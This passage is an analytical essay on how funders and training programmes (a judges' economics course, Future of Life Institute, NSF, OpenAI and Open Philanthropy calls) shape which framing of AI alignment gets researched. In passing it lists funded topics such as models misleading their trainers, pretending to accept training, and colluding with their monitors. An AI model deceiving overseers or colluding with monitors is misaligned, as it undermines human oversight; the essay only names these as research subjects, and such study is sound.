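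The course also seems to have affected criminal sentencing, which it hardly covered. In trial courts between 1992 and 2003, judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to impose a prison sentence after attending. The estimate was 8 points for non-drug crimes and a statistically insignificant 5 points for drug crimes. Ash and colleagues connect this difference to Friedman's support for legalising drugs. This explanation seems doubtful, because the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the two estimates and Butler reports that Friedman stopped teaching the course after its first few years.

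Their broadest claim is that the course could account for 10% of the growth in conservative voting on the appeal courts. They multiply the 5-point estimate for all years by the 40% of judges who attended, which gives 2 points out of a total rise of 20. But the 5-point estimate is indistinguishable from zero, so the true share could be zero or several times larger.

### A change that was already under way

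The effect on language was about half a standard deviation before 1987, when law and economics was new to many judges, and it was weaker later. When Ash and colleagues expanded the comparison to include judges who never attended the course, the effect was no longer significant. They think those judges were learning law and economics from other sources. If so, the course led some judges to use economic language earlier than they otherwise would have.

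Cao's *Quantifying Economic Reasoning in Court* (2020) gives some support to this reading. She found that trial court judges used more economic reasoning if they had attended a law school with a strong law-and-economics tradition, whereas training after appointment did not predict it. The law school result is a correlation, and students already interested in economics may have chosen those schools. Her comparison using dates of attendance found no significant effect of the Manne course, but she says her data probably gave the test too little statistical power. Ash and colleagues, using a different measure and about half a million opinions, did find an effect on language in the trial courts.

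However, what judges learned elsewhere was not independent of Manne and his funders. Manne's centre also ran two-week courses for academics, which more than a thousand professors eventually completed. Butler suggests that applications from judges fell partly because younger judges had already encountered the subject at law school. The professors' course may have helped to create the trend that made the judges' course look less effective. A funder that trains a field's teachers can change the baseline that researchers later use to measure its influence.

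Many of the judges also trained for more than two weeks. Of the 364 active or senior judges who had completed the course by August 1998, 220 had also taken an advanced course in quantitative methods. The centre sent former students reading material and invited them to further events. Ash and colleagues acknowledge that later courses may explain part of the effect, so their results don't show that the effect of a fortnight's teaching can last for years without follow-up.

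### Judges and alignment trainees

The largest difference between the judges and people training in alignment is that judges don't choose their cases, while alignment researchers also decide which questions to ask. The study found no sign that attending the course led to more economics cases, so the change was in how judges decided the cases they were given. The judges therefore provide only indirect evidence about how training steers research.

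The other differences mostly suggest that alignment training could have a stronger effect than Manne's course. Federal judges have their jobs for life and had practised law for years before they took the course. People who join a mentor-led fellowship such as MATS, or a doctoral network such as alignAI, are usually at an earlier stage, train for months or years, and may need their mentor's good opinion to get a job. The labour market also makes the effect of training harder to interpret. If most alignment jobs are in technical safety, a trainee who would have liked to study whose values a chatbot serves may work on the oversight of advanced AI because jobs are available there. Some of the apparent effect of training would then be due to the labour market.

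A programme can influence which framing of alignment its trainees adopt without arguing for either. Robert Carter, a judge and self-described social progressive, told Butler that the course had not changed his views but had led him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. Butler was collecting tributes to Manne, so Carter's testimony is not typical evidence, but it suggests how such an influence could work. A fellowship that began with examples of models deceiving their overseers might leave trainees just as concerned about fairness but more inclined to treat it as a problem for later. One that began with interviews of people harmed by a chatbot might instead lead them to put off the problem of deception.

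Training therefore probably has more lasting effects than a single grant, because trainees keep the skills they learn and the colleagues they meet. This prediction combines separate bodies of evidence, because none of these studies compares the effects of training and a grant on the same people.

Self-selection makes it easy to overstate the effect of training. Manne took judges in the order they applied, whereas a selective alignment programme looks for people who are already able and keen. Suppose 80% of its former trainees work in technical safety five years later. If 70% of all the trainees would have done so anyway, the programme changed the careers of one in ten. The entrepreneurship experiment suggests that the programme might have changed more careers by admitting people who knew less about the field, even if fewer of them had ended up working in it.

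A programme with too many good applicants could measure its effect by using a lottery to decide who starts now and who waits a year. A lottery would improve on Manne's queue, since even the order in which people apply may reflect how keen they are. As with the queue, though, once the second group had been trained, the comparison could no longer show how people who never took part would have fared. To find that out, the programme would also have to follow applicants who lost the lottery and were not offered a later place.

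## Sponsors that paid for both framings: the Future of Life Institute, the US National Science Foundation and OpenAI

Studies of grantees and trainees take a programme's framing as given. Three sponsors help to explain how framings are chosen, because each paid for work under more than one idea of alignment. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, ran a broad grant competition in 2015 and a much narrower one in 2018, both with Elon Musk's money. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, ran a programme on fairness with Amazon and another on safety with Open Philanthropy. OpenAI announced a programme on public participation in May 2023 and one on superhuman AI that December.

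### The 2015 grants

In January 2015 Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute offered about $6 million of it in its first competition. The institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) lists possible topics from several disciplines. Computer scientists could study how to prove that a system meets its specification, whether a system that meets it might still behave badly, and how people can keep control of a running system. Lawyers and philosophers could ask who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm, or whether to ban some autonomous weapons. Economists could study how a society with little employment might flourish. The institute also wanted to pay for summer schools and a centre for AI policy. It expected to spend very roughly 50% on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15%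 on education, depending on the applications.

The range of disciplines was wide, but the institute gave priority to research that would help even if AI came to greatly exceed its current abilities. It also wanted projects that ordinary funders would pass over, and warned that good candidates for its grants would generally not be good candidates for NSF. Its examples include privacy and unemployment but not computer systems that treat social groups unfairly. NSF and Amazon started a programme on that subject four years later.

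The Future of Life Institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. Its *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises all of them but doesn't group them by discipline. The table below groups them by the main work each summary describes.

| Main work | Projects |
|---|---|
| Designing, testing or analysing AI systems | 22 |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 |
| Economics | 3 |
| Law, weapons control and research ethics | 3 |
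| A policy research centre | 1 |
| Workshops, conferences and courses | 4 |

Some projects could go in a different row. One of the economics projects applied theories about incentives to groups of AI systems, and one of the forecasting projects used the mathematics of computation to estimate how quickly AI might surpass human level. Counting both as technical would raise the number of technical projects to 24.

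The announcement lists $1.5 million for the policy centre and a combined $449,000 for the four workshops, conferences and courses. It puts the total for all 37 projects at about $7 million, while the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later archive page, gives $6.5 million. On the lower figure, the centre received 23% of the money, the workshops, conferences and courses 7%, and the other 32 projects 70%, an average of about $142,000 each. If the technical projects were of average size, they received about 48% of the total. The institute therefore seems to have come close to its plan for computer science and policy, but fallen well below its plan for education.

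Alongside technical projects on control, three others aimed to teach AI systems to infer what people want from what they do. This is difficult because people often fail to act on their own preferences. A system that watched someone put off going to the dentist might conclude that they don't care about their teeth. Owain Evans's project aimed to develop methods that allow for such lapses, and to compare the results with people's own judgements about what they prefer. Vincent Conitzer's team planned to survey people about moral questions and build a system that could weigh rights, promises and motives as well as consequences.

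Most of these projects treated values as something an AI system could learn from people in general. Few examined who should decide when people disagree, a question central to the sociotechnical framing. However, Francesca Rossi's project did study how groups of people and machines could make joint decisions within ethical limits.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the competition after reading the first applications and concluding that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded, so it had no part in choosing the topics. It thought the extra projects were very unlikely to have won money from this competition without its contribution, but that some of the winners would probably have found another funder. Some winners may therefore have done the same research without the competition.

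According to Open Philanthropy, the institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants complained that the long application was not worth the effort for so little money, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thinks this may partly explain why deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. If so, the budget guidance steered the programme away from a subject the institute did not want to exclude.

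### A narrower second round

In 2018 the institute ran the competition again with more of Musk's money. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), a project now had to concern artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks, or be a necessary step towards making such AI safe. The institute expected to spend about 70% on computer science and related fields, and the rest on other areas ranging from law to education. Conn (2018) reports in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* that ten projects won.

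The institute gave priority to long-term work in its 2015 call and made it a condition of funding in 2018. It explained that many more organisations had begun to fund and carry out AI safety research since 2015, but that many of them worked on immediate or fairly short-term problems, and it wanted to fund what they left out. This is the institute's own account of its motives, but it fits the preference it had already shown in 2015.

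The institute also told applicants that it would not fund an existing research programme relabelled to fit the call. The rule is hard to enforce because applicants know much more than reviewers about what research they would have done without the grant.

By 2026 the Future of Life Institute had completed the 2015 programme and moved on to other kinds of funding. According to its *Fellowships* page, it has supported doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in technical safety and AI governance since 2021. It took no fellowship applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme, and gave no date for a decision. Earlier that year it had offered grants for religious projects responding to the race to build artificial general intelligence. The institute has therefore stayed interested in very advanced AI while the disciplines it funds have changed.

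### Two programmes at the National Science Foundation

NSF wrote the calls for both of its programmes and reviewed the proposals under the same general criteria, which makes the differences between the programmes easier to interpret. In the first call for its Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, NSF (2019) asked for computing research that would make AI systems fair, transparent and accountable. In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF (2023) asked for ways to design systems with parts that learn from data, such as self-driving cars, and to show with high confidence that these systems are safe. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, was Open Philanthropy's partner in the second programme.

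| | Fairness in AI (2019 call) | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023 call) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned total | $7.6 million | $20 million over two years |
| Expected awards | 6 to 9 | 9 a year |
| Award size | $750,000 to $1.25 million, for up to three years | Up to $800,000 for up to three years, or up to $1.5 million for up to four |
| Example topics | Bias, transparency, accountability, ethical decision-making | Robustness, rare extreme events, reliability in unfamiliar conditions |
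| Required content | New computer science that bears on fairness, a plan to use it in real systems, and measures of success | A safety goal in plain language, the conditions under which it holds, a way to check it, and a plan to validate the check |
| Excluded work | No formal list, but NSF directed work centred on differential privacy (a mathematical way to protect personal data) to another programme | Applying existing methods without attention to safety; work on learning systems that ignores safety; safety gained mainly by improving ordinary performance; defence against attackers |
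| Partner's role in selection | None; Amazon saw only summary figures about the proposals | Partners could observe the review and see proposals and unsigned reviews, but NSF decided |

Most of the exclusions in the safety call are meant to keep out ordinary AI research. A more accurate medical program makes fewer dangerous mistakes, for example, but companies and other funders already pay for accuracy. But NSF also excluded defence against attackers, which many people would call safety research. The Future of Life Institute had funded such work in 2015, through Benjamin Rubinstein's project on how attackers can mislead systems that learn from data.

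The subjects of the two NSF programmes were closer than their names suggest. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will become seriously ill, and most of its training data came from young city dwellers. A team applying to the fairness programme might compare the model's error rates for different groups and design a method that adjusts to those groups. A team applying to the safety programme might design a method that alerts a doctor when a patient differs too much from those in the training data. Both teams would be addressing the model's use on people unlike those in its training data, and some of the mathematics could be the same. A researcher could probably have applied to either programme by emphasising a different part of the same work.

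Both programmes also favoured computational work. NSF expected the lead researcher on a fairness project to be an expert in computer science, and the project had to show "computational innovation". A team that only wanted to interview patients about what they considered fair would have struggled to qualify. NSF's directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences helped run the fairness programme, whereas the computing directorate ran the safety programme alone. Social scientists could get funding more easily through the fairness programme, but mainly as partners in a computing project.

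The partners could have influenced the projects at different points. Amazon had no access to the review, but its researchers could advise a funded team or take its students as interns if the team asked. NSF held two meetings a year for funded teams, one of them in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. A company that may hire a team's students can affect what they work on without choosing any grants. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review and later received information from the projects' reports, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. Open Philanthropy could also learn what kinds of researchers were applying and use that in its own grantmaking.

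The partners' share of the money is hard to work out. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the safety programme, which would be a quarter of the planned total. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that the budgets in its public list of fairness awards leave out Amazon's share. Comparing the two programmes by adding up NSF's listed awards would therefore underestimate the fairness programme's funding.

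NSF has since closed both programmes to new applications. In its last fairness call, NSF (2021) reduced the project budget range to $600,000 to $1 million, citing the expected number of applications and the money available. It announced the final winners in 2022. NSF announced first awards worth $10.9 million for the safety programme, and the second and last deadline passed in January 2024. The programme's larger grants could last four years, so some of that work could continue until 2028.

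### Two programmes at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 each from the company's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, for experiments in setting up a democratic process to decide which rules AI systems should follow, within the law. SiliconANGLE (2023), a technology news site, reported that applicants needed no background in AI or social science. They had to address policy questions from a list about how a model should behave. OpenAI acknowledged that the public might also want a say in matters such as the economic impact of AI, but left these out. The programme therefore covered one half of the sociotechnical framing, whose values a system serves, and mostly set aside the other half, how AI affects people's lives.

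In December 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a programme ten times as large, with support from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. It offered $10 million for technical research on the alignment and safety of superhuman AI. One suggested topic was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which researchers use as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. Another was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. University laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research.

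A single student could therefore receive more from the Superalignment programme than a whole team could from Democratic Inputs. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had to abandon a $300,000 study, a budget three times the fixed Democratic Inputs award but well within the Superalignment range.

Nearly 1,000 people applied for the ten places in the smaller programme, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). About 1% succeeded, compared with about 12% in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. This suggests that many people would have worked on the subject if OpenAI had offered more money. It doesn't show how many could have done it well, because a competition open to people without relevant experience will attract some weak proposals.

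In January 2024 OpenAI began recruiting researchers and engineers to continue the smaller programme in a team called Collective Alignment. In August 2025 the company published a survey of more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave, and changed some of the models' written guidelines in response. OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which answers to act on, so this was closer to consultation than to democratic control.

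The Superalignment team did not last as long, although its grant programme was the larger of the two in 2023. OpenAI set the team up in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, OpenAI dissolved it and moved its work to other groups. The company still supported outside technical research, and later paid into the UK's Alignment Project.

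### Partners or existing communities

The difference between NSF's programmes may have arisen because Amazon and Open Philanthropy brought their own interests to the agency, or because NSF designed separate programmes for existing groups of researchers.

The fairness call contains evidence for both. NSF wrote that building fair and unbiased AI was an important part of Amazon's work. NSF also expected the projects to make people more willing to accept AI systems, which would benefit a company that sells them. But researchers had taken up the subject before the programme began. NSF cited a 2017 forum of the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society that identified fairness as a major challenge, and a 2018 workshop where researchers set out an agenda for studying it. Amazon's money may have made the programme larger or brought it forward, but NSF had good reasons to fund fairness research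 without it.

The partners' interest seems to have mattered more in the safety programme. NSF said the programme built on goals it shared with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme's list of undesirable behaviour includes "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the central worry of the technical safety framing. NSF also wanted "to create a community of researchers", which suggests that the programme was not designed around an existing one.

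NSF hoped to bring together people who design learning systems and people who can reason rigorously about their safety, but parts of that community already existed. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute had found at least one researcher who worked on both, André Platzer, and paid him to adapt a method for checking aircraft collision-avoidance systems to systems that use AI. NSF also did not simply adopt Open Philanthropy's priorities. Open Philanthropy classified its $5 million under potential risks from advanced AI, while NSF's examples came from medicine, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines.

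The published calls don't show who proposed which topics, so they can't settle how much the partners shaped them. An agency and its partner also choose each other, much as students and advisers do. NSF may have had several subjects in mind and looked for a partner interested in each. In that case, the partners would have affected which programmes went ahead but had little influence on what the calls said. Early drafts of the calls would help answer the question, as would evidence of what NSF planned to do if no partner came forward.

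Outside partners explain even less about the framings used by the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy joined the Institute's 2015 competition after the topics had been set, and Musk's money paid for both the broad round and the narrow one. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs had no announced partner. OpenAI's two programmes probably differed because different parts of the organisation ran them, each with its own idea of what the company most needed to learn. A sponsor's name is therefore a weak guide to the framing of its grants. A funder's preferences are easier to see when it writes the call and picks the winners itself, as Open Philanthropy did in 2025.

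## Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving that November, offered about $40 million over five months for research on the safety of advanced AI. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) names 21 research areas and marks the ones the foundation most wanted to fund, so anyone can compare its stated preferences with what it later funded.

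Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks, and asked promising applicants for a fuller plan and a budget. For a small grant, the plan and a short video call would usually be enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and could pay for computing, a single project, a new professor's laboratory or the general work of a research organisation. Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they had barely thought about the topics. It also wanted to gauge demand for this kind of funding.

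### The areas and their marks

The foundation sorted the areas into five groups. Adversarial machine learning covers exercises in which one team tries to make an AI system follow its safety rules and another looks for cases where it breaks them. The group on sophisticated misbehaviour covers whether models mislead the people who train and test them. Model transparency is the study of what happens inside a model. "Trust from first principles" covers theories that could predict a model's behaviour without a detailed understanding of the model. The last group, alternative approaches, contains two areas that did not fit elsewhere.

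A star marks an area that Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund, and a dagger marks one where proposals faced a high bar.

| Group | Starred | Unmarked | Daggered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Model transparency | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Trust from first principles | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Alternative approaches | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
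| All groups | 8 | 10 | 3 | 21 |

Half of the stars are in the adversarial group, where most of the work is experiments on existing kinds of model. The three daggers mark designing new language models that are easier to understand than today's, conceptual work about the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

Open Philanthropy advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid those marked with a dagger and ideally pick one marked with a star. A researcher who could either design a more transparent model or study the inside of an existing one therefore had a good reason to propose studying the existing one. If many applicants reasoned like this, the marks changed the mix of proposals before anyone at the foundation had read them. Some applicants may not have seen the daggers, however, because Open Philanthropy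 (2025) left them out of its list of the 21 areas when it announced the call on a discussion forum.

The dagger on new approaches to superintelligence is surprising, because one of the foundation's two reasons for the call was to find safety techniques that would still work on superintelligent systems. It wrote that it was far from confident that any existing technique would, and that the problem seemed to need fundamental research. It did not explain the daggers. Perhaps it expected many weak proposals for grand new research agendas, which take a long time to assess. It may also have worried that such research would take too long. In a footnote to the original version, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the foundation acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce usable techniques, but thought there might still be enough time for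 it to help.

The foundation was open to theoretical research. It starred work that draws on a model's internal structure to estimate how often the model will do something harmful but very rare. The call also included theoretical work on why models cope well with some new situations and badly with others, but without a star.

### Whose values

None of the 21 areas covers the question of whose values an AI system should serve. One unmarked area, on the "psychology" of language models, includes the question of whether models have stable values of their own. Another is about models that get undeserved high scores from human raters. Research in that area deals with how a model might fool raters. It doesn't cover who the raters are or what a developer should do when they disagree.

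A team could have applied to test whether the mental-health chatbot flatters the people who rate it, but the call had no obvious area for a team studying whether users, clinicians or the company should define good advice. The foundation expected to fund some work outside its list but gave priority to the listed areas. It also told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its two reasons for the call, both of which concern keeping AI systems under human control.

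The call was for technical safety research, so the omission doesn't show that the foundation refused to fund work on the question elsewhere. The foundation referred people whose proposals didn't fit to its separate calls on AI governance and on tests of what models can do.

### How evaluators' knowledge can shape a field

Open Philanthropy warned that its list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew well. It did not claim that the listed areas were objectively the most important, and it expected its priorities to change.

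The team members' careers fit this warning. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a fellowship placement with the team, the programme officer Max Nadeau used to research the robustness and interpretability of machine learning. Another programme officer, Jake Mendel, came from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and lists interpretability among his subjects. The adversarial and transparency groups, which are closest to those subjects, contain 12 of the 21 areas and five of the eight stars. But many other researchers were working on the same subjects, so a team with different backgrounds might have written a similar list.

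Familiarity can matter even if an evaluator tries to treat every subject equally. Suppose an evaluator scores proposals out of ten, knows that the average proposal deserves a 5, and funds anything that probably deserves at least a 7. A sensible evaluator doesn't take a first impression at face value, and moves it towards the average if there is reason to doubt it:

estimate = 5 + trust × (first impression − 5)

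Two proposals look like an 8 to an evaluator. One is in the evaluator's own field, where they give first impressions a weight of 0.8, so they estimate its quality at 7.4 and it gets a grant. The other is in an unfamiliar field, where the weight is only 0.5, so the estimate is 6.5 and it fails. The lower weight also raises the estimate for a proposal that looks like a 2, from 2.6 to 3.5, but both scores are far too low for a grant. If only the best proposals win, uncertainty mostly hurts unfamiliar subjects.

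A 300-word form could make this worse because it gives the evaluator little evidence to correct a first impression. But it also helps outsiders, who can propose an idea with little effort. Applicants to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition had complained that a long form was not worth the effort for a small grant. The net effect depends on how many outsiders the short form attracted and how many of them got past the first stage, and the foundation does not appear to have published either number.

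Applicants can also become familiar with the work that evaluators already know. Under the forum announcement, a commenter asked what commonly goes wrong with proposals. Someone from the funder's side mentioned a poor understanding of earlier work and a lack of experience with machine learning projects. They suggested reading the papers that the call linked to under the relevant area, and advised people without machine learning experience to work with someone who had it. Reviewers in most fields would give similar advice, but the foundation had chosen the papers, so applicants who followed the advice would start from the same literature as the evaluators. If they won funding, their own papers could appear in the next reading list.

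Consulting other people weakens this cycle. Open Philanthropy drew up its 2025 list with technical advisers. According to the MATS page, fellows on the team may write sections of future calls, which usually involves long literature reviews and consulting many outsiders. How much this helps depends on who the outsiders are. Asking 20 interpretability researchers would improve the section on interpretability, but probably wouldn't lead the team to add one on whose values count.

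### What the call paid for

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) credits the call with helping to more than triple the foundation's giving to technical safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 total covers more than 200 grants, including some made outside the call. If the call cost the planned $40 million, it accounted for about a quarter of that total, but the foundation had said it might spend substantially more.

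Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published the number of applications or the awards in each area, so outsiders can't check whether starred areas received more money, or whether any work in areas marked with a dagger was funded. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists the recipients of an earlier $16.6 million competition by research direction, including six or more in interpretability. A similar list for 2025, with the number of applications in each area, would show whether the stars and daggers affected the foundation's choices as well as applicants' plans.

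In September 2025 Ohio State University's data analytics institute, TDAI (2025), announced that the computer scientist Huan Sun had won two grants through the call. One is for studying AI agents that operate a computer and depart from what the user wanted even though the request was harmless. This is close to a starred area, in which Open Philanthropy particularly wanted research on failures that could arise in ordinary use. The other is for studying the limits of transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. These limits include the "reversal curse", where a model that has learned that A is B may fail to work out that B is A.

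The reversal curse is a general weakness in reasoning, and a researcher could study it without any interest in safety. TDAI says the project aims to develop better safeguards. This may be a real change of purpose, since a safeguard that relies on a model's reasoning will fail where the reasoning does, or it may be a new description of research that Sun would have done anyway. The announcement doesn't show which is true. The Future of Life Institute had already warned applicants to its own competition against this kind of relabelling.

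Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, had also funded related safety research by Sun earlier in 2025. So Open Philanthropy did not bring Sun into the field, though its grants may have allowed Sun's group to do more.

The move is easier to see in a grant to Emma Pierson at the University of California, Berkeley, although the grant record doesn't say whether it came through the call. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* (2025), Pierson had developed a method for finding features of a text that predict an outcome. In restaurant reviews, for example, it might find that mentions of quick service go with higher ratings. The grant pays for Pierson to test whether the method can find features of users' requests that lead AI models to give harmful answers.

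Pierson changed subject but kept largely the same method. The grant pays $499,597 over three years, or about $167,000 a year. Myers estimated that it took an extra $1 million a year to persuade a biomedical scientist to change topic even modestly. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests how a technical call can recruit people cheaply. A researcher who can apply an existing method to a new problem has little to relearn. The same researcher would have to give up much more to spend three years interviewing users of a mental-health chatbot.

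Good Ventures records a grant of $1.1 million through the call to Redwood Research, for collaborations with outside researchers on the call's topics. Redwood pioneered research on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned and on whether models only pretend to accept their training, both of which are starred in the call. The collaborations would pass on Redwood's approach, because outside researchers would learn the subject from some of the people who defined it.

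By March 2026, Ohio State's researchers had received more than $800,000 from the foundation, according to TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026). The money funded work on AI systems that generalise badly, agents that behave in unintended ways, and models that collude with the systems meant to monitor them. All three topics resemble areas in the call. The recap covers a seminar where the university's head of foundation relations presented Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences to academics as possible funders. None of the four Schmidt calls presented there was about whose values AI should serve. A professor whose safety proposal was rejected by one funder might have adapted it for the other, but the seminar offered less to a professor interested in the sociotechnical framing.

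### The criticism of informal selection

Only a few people chose among the proposals. In a late-2025 job advert, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), Coefficient Giving wrote that the team had three grantmakers. It expected to rely heavily on their views about individual grants, and often about entire research agendas. It also told candidates that grantmakers have an "outsized influence" on the field and set incentives for all of it.

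Earlier in 2025, the head of a small advocacy group published a long criticism of AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy. It concerned grants for AI governance, which covers laws and policy, rather than technical research. The critic argued that the funders judged applications by intuition, without written scoring rules, and sent rejections with no scores and few reasons. The critic also checked the careers of grantmakers at five large funders. Nearly all of those with grantmaking experience had gained it within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and hardly any had worked at a traditional foundation. Many had been researchers, which the critic thought made them too keen on research and too reluctant to fund political advocacy.

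The critic had a stake, because several of these funders had turned the group down and it had run out of money. A rejection letter without scores doesn't prove that nobody kept scores, and online profiles can leave out relevant experience. Still, the argument that grantmakers prefer the kind of work they used to do closely resembles Open Philanthropy's own warning about its list.

Part of the criticism applies less to the technical call. One complaint was that governance funders can't learn from their mistakes, because nobody knows whether a policy paper made a catastrophe less likely. Technical grantmakers have the same long-run problem, but they can see within a year or two whether an experiment worked. Open Philanthropy also published eligibility criteria for each technical area and told applicants which areas it preferred. It did not publish a way to compare two eligible proposals in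 the same area, so the criticism still partly applies there.

The job advert gives mixed evidence on whether the foundation recruits from a narrow circle. Candidates did not need to have published safety research, and someone with three years of other professional work could qualify for the middle of the three grades with as little as six months in the field. But the foundation wanted people with well-developed views about catastrophic risks from AI and which technical research would reduce them. These criteria would bring in people from different professions more readily than people who think alignment is mainly about something other than catastrophic risk.

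The critic proposed that funders publish their criteria, score applications on each one, and let grantmakers overrule the total if they explain why. This would help applicants and make favouritism harder, but it would not by itself make the selection neutral between the two framings of alignment. If a funder gave 40 points out of 100 for reducing the risk that an AI system pursues unintended goals, a study of whose values the system serves would still lose, though its authors would know why and others could dispute the weighting.

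### The case for expert judgement and speed

A score sheet works best when a funder can specify a good result in advance, such as a number of shelter beds. In research, the most valuable proposal may be one that nobody anticipated when writing the criteria. Evaluators also need to know whether someone has already done an experiment and whether the proposed version could work, which few people outside a young field can judge. The Hughes Institute's investigators, who produced more highly cited papers than comparable scientists, were also chosen by experts who considered the person more than the plan.

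Coefficient Giving explains that by early 2025 more capable models had made safety experiments easier, and that the field lacked money and people more than promising lines of research. Because the subject changes so fast, a slow competition might have funded experiments on models that had become obsolete. The foundation changed its approval process for this call so that the team could move faster, and other teams later considered doing the same.

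The team still struggled to keep up. Open Philanthropy originally promised decisions within roughly two months of an application, but the later version of the call counts the two months from the full proposal. In the job advert, Coefficient Giving wrote that the team had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the foundation's AI teams, describes a wider shortage, with dozens of philanthropists hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next several years and only a tiny number of advisers able to find and check things to fund.

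If experts are that scarce, scoring every proposal at length would mean fewer grants. But scarcity also gives each expert's preferences more influence. Three grantmakers who all overlook a subject can leave it unfunded, whereas 30 with varied backgrounds probably would not. The foundation's plan to hire more people could answer some of the criticism without slowing decisions, provided the new recruits know about different subjects.

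In a letter, the foundation's chief executive warns of a related danger, which is that funders can think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". The chief executive wants staff to be open to what grantees know, but also to take more responsibility for solving whole problems, which would give staff more reason to direct the work. The chief executive leaves each team to find the balance.

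### From a high bar to the largest grant

Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported in July that Coefficient Giving had promised $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that hopes to align superintelligence through theory and rigorous experiments. The grant is a good test of whether the 2025 priorities lasted. Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, and Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*, a profile on a jobs site, lists its founders as researchers from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group.

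Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million as guaranteed and $52 million as dependent on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical research, arguing that the best models can now make real progress on theory and that theory offers more ways to check an answer than experiments aimed at raising a score on some measure.

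In the 2025 call, this work would have fitted best under the theoretical study of how models generalise, which had no mark, or new approaches to superintelligence, which had a dagger. Yet the grant is four times the call's entire planned budget and 32 times the usual maximum for a single award, so the list did not determine the foundation's priorities for long.

It is less clear that the foundation changed its mind about theory. It had set a high bar for theory rather than excluding it, and a team with Irving's experience may have cleared that bar. The foundation had also funded theory before. Its grants database, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses and a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research connecting AI safety with computational complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to solve. Those grants were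 small compared with $160 million, so the scale of its support for theory certainly changed, whatever its staff had thought of the subject in 2025.

Advances in AI are one possible explanation. A funder who expects superintelligence within a few years has little reason to pay for fundamental research if it usually takes decades, but might get results in time if AI systems can do much of the work. In that case, the foundation would have applied its old reasoning to new facts. More money and an available team would also have made it more likely to fund this research, and the public accounts don't show how much each cause contributed.

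Another 2026 grant suggests a wider interest in theory. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. It also kept funding the subjects it had starred, recommending more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Its large grants now covered theory as well as experiments, and all three grants fit the technical safety framing. The foundation had become much more flexible about how to keep advanced AI under control, but the question of whose values AI should serve was no more central to its technical programme.

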